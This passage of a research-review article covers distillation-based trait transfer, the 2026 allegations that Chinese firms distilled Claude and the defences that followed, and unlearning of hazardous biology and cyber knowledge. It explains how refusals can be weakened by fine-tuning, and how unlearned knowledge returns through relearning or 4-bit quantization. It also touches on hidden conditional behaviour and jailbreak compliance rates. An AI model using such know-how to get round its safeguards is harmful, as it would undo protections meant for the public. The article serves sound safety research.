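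Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the trait direction and by 2, 10 and 6 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so the skill dominates. Dividing these averages by the variances, 0.02 and about 10.7, gives 50 and about 0.6, so the trait now dominates. The developer can amplify the resulting direction to see how it changes the model's answers, then remove it. Egan and colleagues report that this method identified animal preferences in Qwen 2.5 7B, and that removing the direction suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance.

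The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret it. It can also miss traits that pass on unevenly. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since such a trait is unlikely to appear in everything the student does, but a trait can be dangerous because it appears only under rare conditions. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector and a repair for traits carried by a model's output vocabulary. The detector scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The remaining risk the paper identifies is conditional behaviour deeper in the network. It withholds its recipe for planting such behaviour because it has no comparable defence.

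## Distillation of closed models by competitors

A company can also distil a competitor's closed model, whose weights are secret. If the competitor sells access to the model, the company can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that models trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the usual safeguards.

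### What reaches the student

A student learns only from what the collector records, which includes the teacher's answers and often its tool use, such as running code. The record sometimes includes the teacher's written reasoning, though developers often show users only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the full reasoning as especially valuable training data because it can contain information the answer leaves out. A collector can also have the teacher grade other answers and train the student on the grades.

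Some safeguards can't pass to the student model because they are not part of the teacher model. Developers of closed models run separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, and they check accounts and ban abusers.

A student could learn to refuse by training on the teacher's refusals, but a collector who wants programming skill will keep almost none of them. Programming questions seldom lead to a refusal, and the collector has good reason to discard any that do occur. Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary helpful answers like those that remain can weaken refusal even in a model that already has it. Hidden transfer of the teacher's traits is also unlikely to teach the student to refuse, because it is usually weak between models with different starting weights.

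Skills that work for attacks can pass to the student even when every request is harmless, so the collector wouldn't have to get past any refusals. OpenAI points out that a student trained on ordinary coding and defensive security answers may learn such skills.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

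| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic said it traced each campaign to its company with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the attributions without the underlying records.

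Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, a student model's restrictions can reflect its developer's aims even when the training text comes from another company's model.

The reported figures grew sharply in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic attributed over 12 million exchanges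 during 14 days in July to DeepSeek.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their customers' conversations to Claude, including some with sensitive information, and used the responses as training data. Exame also reports an allegation that Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were talking to its Kimi model. If that is true, anyone who tested Kimi's safety through Moonshot's service may have been testing Claude part of the time.

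In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory dated September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

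The dates in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. But Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used the data for later versions.

### The replies and the question of motive

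DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and urged the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears".

The Commerce Ministry replied at more length, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. It accused the US of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models. It also objected that US security agencies were treating individual companies' interests as national security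 matters.

The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary practice, and Anthropic says so too. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer official distillation services. The disagreement is about whether the developer has given permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, so American companies may train on its outputs, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's own post alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) described the February allegations as violations of corporate law. Terms of service and regional restrictions like these protect a company's revenue, and breaking them doesn't by itself endanger anyone else.

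The complaint also suits Anthropic's commercial and political interests. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow Chinese AI. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for those restrictions, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips and what looks like Chinese innovation comes partly from American models. Chinese models are also winning American customers because they are cheaper. None of this makes the allegations false, and OpenAI has made similar ones, including in a submission to the House Select Committee on China that Just Security describes. But the safety claim needs separate evidence, because proof that a company copied Claude would not show that the copy is dangerous.

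### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic wrote in February that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but it reported no test of such a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues more cautiously that copying a model's abilities without its safety measures may put powerful, unprotected models into use. Distillation clearly does not copy external classifiers or account checks, but whether it copies refusal behavior needs testing.

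The best comparisons involve openly distilled models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had curated with R1. Because the starting models are public, outsiders can compare each distilled model with the one it was built on. Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* and found that a distilled model was less safe than the safety-trained Llama model it came from.

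That result shows that the fine-tuning did damage, but not that learning from a teacher caused it. Training on worked solutions from another source might have weakened refusal just as much. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the smaller student models also had only supervised training on examples, without the final stage of reinforcement learning that was meant partly to make their teacher, R1, harmless.

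Restoring some of the lost safety seems to take little training data. In *STAR-1* (2025), Zijun Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose by 40% on average across four benchmarks, and reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. A developer with the resources to process millions of exchanges could easily do the same. If its model still doesn't refuse harmful requests, the developer probably gave refusals low priority.

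Comparisons between companies can't separate the two causes. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. This is strong evidence that R1 was easier to misuse, but the models differed in their data, safety training and much else, so the gap is weak evidence about the effects of distillation.

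An experiment from July 2026 had a better control. According to the security software vendor Penligent, the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The student improved at finance, and the researchers found no statistically significant transfer of the teacher's selective answering on a separate set of sensitive prompts. They also trained a version on hints the student had generated itself, and it did almost as well at finance as the one taught by DeepSeek's model.

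This fits the idea that training on a narrow set of questions passes on a skill without the teacher's rules about what to answer. If a student can learn a teacher's financial reasoning without its reticence on sensitive prompts, a student trained on a teacher's code may not learn its refusal to help with weapons. But this is one study of one pair of models, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. The study also measured reticence on sensitive prompts, not refusal of dangerous requests.

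Most of the evidence about the models at the centre of the dispute concerns their abilities. Anthropic cites GLM-5.3, developed by Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, able to build complete exploits. That assessment doesn't show how much of the ability came from Claude, or how often the model refuses requests to use it. To find out, someone would have to train two versions of GLM-5.3 that differed only in whether their training data included Claude's outputs, then give both the same harmful requests. In practice, only Z.AI could train those two versions.

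OpenAI has done a similarly structured internal study, starting every run from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from the final answers, summaries of reasoning and tool use that users normally see. Other students also got the teacher's exact reasoning, so that the researchers could measure how much more cyber ability this passed on. The study measured skill, and testing safeguards would also require counting refusals.

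Several of the accused companies also publish their models' weights, so users can fine-tune away any refusals the student model learned. This supports Anthropic's warning that open release multiplies the risk, but users can also remove refusals from open models trained without distillation.

A laboratory that trains a model without distillation can also skip the safety work, so the danger distillation adds depends on how much ability it supplies. The think tank CNAS (2026) points to Chinese military and security bodies that have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers, and warns that more capable models would help state hackers. If those models would have been nearly as good without Claude's outputs, stopping distillation would do little to prevent either.

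Estimates of how much distillation contributes vary. The US agencies call it the "critical core" of Chinese development. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more skeptical and treats the number of exchanges as a crude measure of impact. Training on a teacher's outputs can unexpectedly make a student worse, so using them well is a research problem. Wildeford takes the threat seriously but also considers the size of the transfer unclear. Distillation probably does make strong models available sooner, and their missing safeguards mostly reflect what the developer did afterwards.

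### Anthropic's October defences

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, based on "early evidence", that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The measurement behind this claim covers only reasoning tokens. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic found that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens than before, which is a cut of 90 to 99%. The summary attached to Anthropic's post describes this as a fall of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", although a competitor can still train on ordinary answers.

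The defences restrict how reasoning data can move between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalise persistent offenders with bans and usage limits. Anthropic described the system as about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* stresses that the figures are the company's own measurements, without an independent audit, and that distillers may have moved to other providers. The figures also omit any extraction that Anthropic doesn't recognise. Suppose its monitoring counted 100 units of stolen reasoning before the change and 1 after, a 99% cut. If another 9 units now escape the monitoring, the real cut is 90%. An auditor would need access to the traffic records to estimate how much extraction goes undetected.

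OpenAI reports that in an internal test with automated attackers, the average success rate for recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure successful attacks in a test, whereas Anthropic estimates the amount of data taken in real use. OpenAI compared a new model with new safeguards to an older model with its original ones, so the new safeguards may not account for the entire drop.

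### Costs to honest users and researchers

Anthropic says its classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Even a rate this low can affect many people, because most requests are honest. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attempts to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches them all. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also block about 1,000 honest requests, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests would be honest. The real proportion depends on how common the attempts are and how far below 0.1% the rate is.

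Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, according to KultureGeek. This makes repeated probing expensive, but honest customers may have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Some customers have also had to adapt their software because new accounts can no longer alter certain parts of an earlier conversation. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens in traffic.

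Defences against distillation are especially likely to affect researchers. Someone who studies bias or refusal may send thousands of nearly identical prompts, and Anthropic lists high volume and repetitive structure among the signs of a distillation attack. In February it also tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's reasoning supports its answer needs to see that reasoning, which the new defences protect.

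The US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the collected data is less useful. This would be harder on researchers mistaken for distillers than an open refusal, because they could unknowingly publish results about a model that behaves differently for everyone else.

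## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

A model that refuses to help build a weapon may still contain a lot of knowledge about how to do it, and anyone who has its weights can train the refusals away. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a user who gets past the refusals finds nothing useful. In 2024, a method now known as RMU lowered models' scores on questions about hazardous biology and computer security to near the level of random guessing. Later experiments restored much of that knowledge with a little further training, so researchers now judge unlearning methods largely by how well they resist relearning.

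### The WMDP benchmark

Measuring a model's hazardous knowledge requires questions about it, but a public list of questions on bioweapons could itself help an attacker. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore asked about related knowledge. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each about something that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or is a component of it. The paper reports 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public dataset.

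Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public set is a reasonable substitute for the private one. A low score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't prove that it could help, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

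### How RMU scrambles activations

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. It fine-tunes a model on two collections of text: a forget set about the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. At one chosen layer, let h(x) be the activations of the model in training for a text x, and h₀(x) those of an unchanged copy. RMU minimises the average of

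‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where x_f comes from the forget set and x_r from the retain set. The vector u is random, c sets its length, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards the same random point, so later layers receive almost no information about what the text said. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

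Suppose a hazardous text has the activations (3, 1), the random target is (0, 5) and an ordinary text has the activations (2, 2). The first term starts at 9 + 16 = 25 and the second at zero. An update that moves the hazardous text's activations to (1, 4) and the ordinary text's to (2, 1) lowers the first term to 2 and raises the second to α. With α = 10, the total falls to 12, so the update improves the loss. With α = 30, the total rises to 32, so reducing the loss requires an update that changes the ordinary text's activations less.

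The original scores come from a first version of the method, called CUT, which used a more specific target. CUT compared the model's activations when a prompt called it a novice at, for example, penetration testing with its activations when a prompt called it an expert, then pushed activations in the direction from expert to novice. In the table, 25% on WMDP is the score expected from random guessing. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench tests conversational ability.

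| Test | Zephyr 7B before | Zephyr 7B after CUT | Yi 34B before | Yi 34B after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (%) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (%) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

The three older methods in the comparison all did much worse. The best of them on biology, SCRUB, left Zephyr's biology score at 45.2% and lowered its MMLU score to 53.7%.

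The average MMLU score hides some loss of knowledge in subjects close to the unlearned material. Scores held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security, which would make the model less useful to students of those two subjects. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh such losses.

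They also looked for hidden knowledge. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the method does more than mask the knowledge. An automated search for prompts that break refusals succeeded on the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced gibberish. The search used one question from each of the two subjects. Neither test trains the model's weights further, however, and CUT had changed only three neighbouring layers, so the other layers kept whatever facts they stored.

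Researchers still commonly compare unlearning methods by question accuracy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, scored lower than RMU on WMDP for two small models and slightly higher on MMLU. We can't tell from those scores alone whether UUE removes more knowledge or blocks it more thoroughly.

### Removing data and removing a capability

Researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They propose the name "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Someone who asks a company to delete their medical records from a model is asking for untraining, while a government that wants to remove the model's knowledge of enhancing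 viruses is asking for unlearning.

Suppose a model's training data includes 1,000 documents about a dangerous technique, and a developer has found 50 of them. Untraining should produce a model like one trained on everything except those 50, which would still contain knowledge of the technique from the other 950. Unlearning should produce a model like one trained on none of the 1,000. Because the developer can supply only 50 examples, unlearning has to generalise from them, as ordinary learning does from its training data.

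Untraining has an established mathematical definition. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, S the examples to remove and U the model after removal. Because training involves chance, both retraining and removal can produce many different sets of weights. Removal succeeds if, for every collection R of possible weights,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no property of the weights can be more than about 10.5% likelier in one case than in the other. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition of unlearning that replaces S with every example of the concept in D.

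Untraining and unlearning need different tests. For untraining, a tester can use a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. A model could pass this test on all 50 documents and still explain the technique. A tester who demands wrong answers about the 50 documents, however, would fail a perfectly untrained model, because it can work out the answers from the rest of its training data. To test unlearning, testers have to ask about material outside the forget set and check whether the knowledge can come back.

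WMDP calls for unlearning in this stricter sense, and nobody can list every document that taught a large model about cyberattacks. Triantafillou and colleagues also limit their definition to concepts for which removing a well-defined part of the data makes sense. Virus enhancement may qualify, but hacking is a harder case because some of the skill comes from ordinary programming text that a developer would want to keep.

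### What further training brings back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured relearning with a design from 2024 that helps distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned facts. They split the material into parts of 80% and 20% that shared as little information as possible. After unlearning both parts, they fine-tuned the model on the larger part and tested it on the smaller. Any facts from the smaller part that the model recovered had probably remained in its weights after unlearning.

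Llama 3.1 8B answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning, 28.7% after RMU and 54.6% after the further training, which restored about 90% of the lost accuracy. In biology, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and then rose to 49.8%, recovering about 62% of the loss. RMU also lowered MMLU scores more than in the original experiments, from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity run and to 45.5% in the biology run.

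Relearning can also happen by accident. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.2 3B forget facts about celebrities until it answered no questions about them correctly. They then trained it on 1,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs unrelated to those facts. Afterward, the model answered between 14% and 33% of the questions correctly, depending on the unlearning method. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for customer service could bring back some of the forgotten knowledge without noticing.

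### What rounding brings back

A user can also recover unlearned knowledge without any training, by compressing the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that had unlearned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

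The table shows how closely models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match. Gradient ascent trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this more gently. Both methods in the table also penalise drift from the original model on other text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
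| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, both unlearned models scored as if they had never been trained on the novels. Quantization moved their scores most of the way back to that of the quantized original model. It barely changed the score of the retrained model, which had never been trained on the novels. On the news articles, two more elaborate 4-bit methods gave nearly the same results.

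Unlearning methods change a model's weights only slightly to avoid damaging it, and rounding the weights to fewer bits erases many of these changes. Zhang and colleagues define the rounding step at N bits as the largest weight in a block divided by 2ᴺ⁻¹. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If weights are spread evenly between the steps, a weight that moves by 1 has a 4% chance of rounding to a new value at 4 bits and a 64% chance at 8 bits.

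Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes, confined to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted text. With gradient ascent and the drift penalty, this lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. It also lowered the model's score on related material it was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5. In another combination, the full-precision model's score on trivia questions fell from 6.7 to zero. Changes large enough to survive rounding seem hard to confine to one subject.

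These experiments used news and fiction, so they don't measure how much hazardous knowledge quantization would recover. But the rounding argument applies to any small weight change, and 4-bit copies of open models are common because they run on cheaper hardware.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

These methods may fail only because they poorly imitate a model that never learned the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving a model a perfect example to imitate. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. The example was a second model of the same design, trained only on the English half. They call it the oracle, and it corresponds to training on perfectly filtered data.

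They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until almost no difference remained. They trained a third model, with random starting weights, in the same way. Finally, they trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps. The former bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the randomly initialised one learned it at about the oracle's speed. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

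Two models can agree on practically every output and still differ in what they have stored. For example, a model with two weights could output ab, where a stores a fact and b controls whether the fact reaches the output. The original model has a = 5 and b = 1, and unlearning trains the output towards zero. The gradient for b is proportional to a, and the gradient for a is proportional to b, so b at first changes five times as fast as a. With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant at 24. Training therefore ends at b = 0, which keeps the fact from reaching the output, and a = √24 ≈ 4.9, which leaves the stored fact almost intact.

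A new model that starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 ends at b = 0 and a ≈ 0.17. Both models then output zero. If someone trains them to output 5, the first gradient for b is 28 times larger in the old model, because it is proportional to a. Large networks are far more complicated, but they also have many weight settings that give the same outputs, and training tends to find one near where it started.

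### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed Korean or multiplication with one of three methods, including RMU, and distilled the resulting model into a randomly initialised student of the same size, using the original pretraining text without labels. That text still contained Korean, but the student had to match the teacher's uninformative predictions on those passages, so it had little Korean to learn.

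The students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher retained capabilities that its outputs didn't show, and the student was trained only on those outputs. Starting the student from random weights also helps, because hidden traits pass through unrelated outputs mainly when teacher and student share a starting point.

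The quality of the teacher's outputs limits how good the student can be. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher solved only 62% of the wanted problems and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the other students, but better than the RMU model itself.

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training the model in the first place. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The starting weights of the student are

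θ = (1 − α)θ_s + αβN,

where θ_s is the unlearned model and N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that meets a noise value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. The repair stops when the student has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

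Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repair took longer. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to repair time, and α = 0.2 already helped noticeably. For arithmetic, useful gains began at about α = 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the model trained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

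UNDO's results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, so each weight shrank by a quarter. This made the unlearned models more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack in both biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and ability. The researchers blame too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but confirming it would require running the full repair.

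Even with a saving of 20% to 40% over a full training run, the method still needs a very large amount of compute for a frontier model. It makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little compute.

### Repairs within the unlearning step

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning itself remove more, which would avoid the cost of distillation. Yang and colleagues looked for the neurons that change during unlearning. They score a neuron's influence on an answer y to a question x as

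h × ∂P(y|x)/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P(y|x) is the probability of the answer. A positive score means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means it works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive scores should shrink. With the usual methods, the negative scores grew more than the positive ones shrank.

Suppose one neuron adds 4 to a fact's score. An unlearning method can bring the score to zero by reducing that 4 or by making another neuron contribute −4. In the second case, if later training weakens the blocking neuron's contribution to −1, the score rises to 3. Yang and colleagues call these blocking neurons spurious unlearning neurons. Their fix, SSIUU, penalizes changes in negative influences, so training has to work mainly by reducing positive ones.

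The table gives the share of forgotten celebrity facts that models answered correctly after further training, either on 10% of the forgotten facts or on ordinary instructions. The test questions did not include the facts used for retraining.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: some forgotten facts (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: ordinary instructions (%) | Qwen 2.5 3B: some forgotten facts (%) | Qwen 2.5 3B: ordinary instructions (%) |
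|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

SSIUU did best in every column, but on Llama its lead over the next method was small. Many of the scores look like fractions with small denominators (68.42% is 13/19, for instance), so they may be based on only a few dozen questions. If so, a one-point gap between SSIUU and RMU means very little.

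Xiao and colleagues explain relearning through the activations. They break the activations for hazardous text into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and the rest form a long tail of minor ones. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often undid more than 90% of that change. Their simplified theory puts the share recovered after T steps at

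1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along a component and k is a constant. If kT = 3, a component with variance 1 recovers 95% of its old value and one with variance 0.01 recovers about 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, which forces unlearning to change mainly the minor ones. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of feed-forward layers unlike the originals. They also combined it with CIR, a 2025 technique that removes dominant components from the gradients instead. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity.

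| Method | MMLU (%) | WMDP after unlearning (%) | WMDP after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | not applicable |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

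The method in the last row improves greatly on RMU. It scores not far above guessing after relearning and loses almost nothing on MMLU. In biology, the same combination reached 26.4%. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, though, and adding MCU to RMU without CIR hardly helped. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that MCU reduces the gap between the last two columns from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that reduction comes from the model with MCU scoring higher before relearning, and the other 5.6 points come from its lower score afterwards.

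To check whether the choice of components matters, they removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead. The cybersecurity score after relearning was then about 37%, no better than with CIR alone, which supports their account.

They did not test quantization, and list it as future work. This is a serious omission for open models, because a method that barely affects the rest of the model may make changes so small that 4-bit rounding erases them.

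### Filtering the data before training

A developer could avoid the problem by never training on the hazardous text, because a model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for quantization or ordinary fine-tuning to bring back. Lee and colleagues used a model trained on filtered data as the standard for all other methods in their experiments.

Filtering is harder in practice than in those experiments, because a program can separate Korean from English almost perfectly, but hazardous virology overlaps with vaccine research. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern pretraining. Filtering also requires developers to decide what to exclude before training starts. With unlearning, they can respond to a danger discovered later and still keep the original model, which Li and colleagues suggest offering to approved users such as virologists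 and security professionals.

Filtering can't stop users from teaching the model the missing material, as Li and colleagues note. Relearning tests measure how much work that takes compared with reteaching a model that once had the knowledge. In these tests, UNDO has matched filtering for Korean and arithmetic in very small models. The comparison is still missing for hazardous knowledge, because the main tests of MCU, SSIUU and UNDO on larger models compare them with other unlearning methods. For a model intended for open-weight release, filtering seems safer wherever the subject is narrow enough to identify.

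### Choosing what to forget

Most experiments begin with a forget set that someone else has prepared. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the developer has only a request, such as to stop reproducing a particular song. They collected 4,616 hit songs and 50 books and asked for the removal of 50 works at a time from models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

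Finding all the relevant text is hard because it gets copied into other documents. The lyrics of *Never Gonna Give You Up* appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. Some songs released after a training corpus was complete also had lines in it, in one case because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models completed passages even after every exact match was removed from their training data. A filter that looks for known documents would have the same problem.

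They built forget sets in two main ways. One used standard search tools to find related passages in the training data. The other used the exact passages that the evaluation would later test. A real developer couldn't do this, but it shows what a perfect search might achieve. They then applied three unlearning methods to each forget set. The table gives averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. "Suppressed" means the net reduction in the number of passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1%.

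| Forget set and method | Requested works suppressed (%) | Other works suppressed (%) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Search results, UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Search results, RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Exact passages, SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Exact passages, UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| Exact passages, RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

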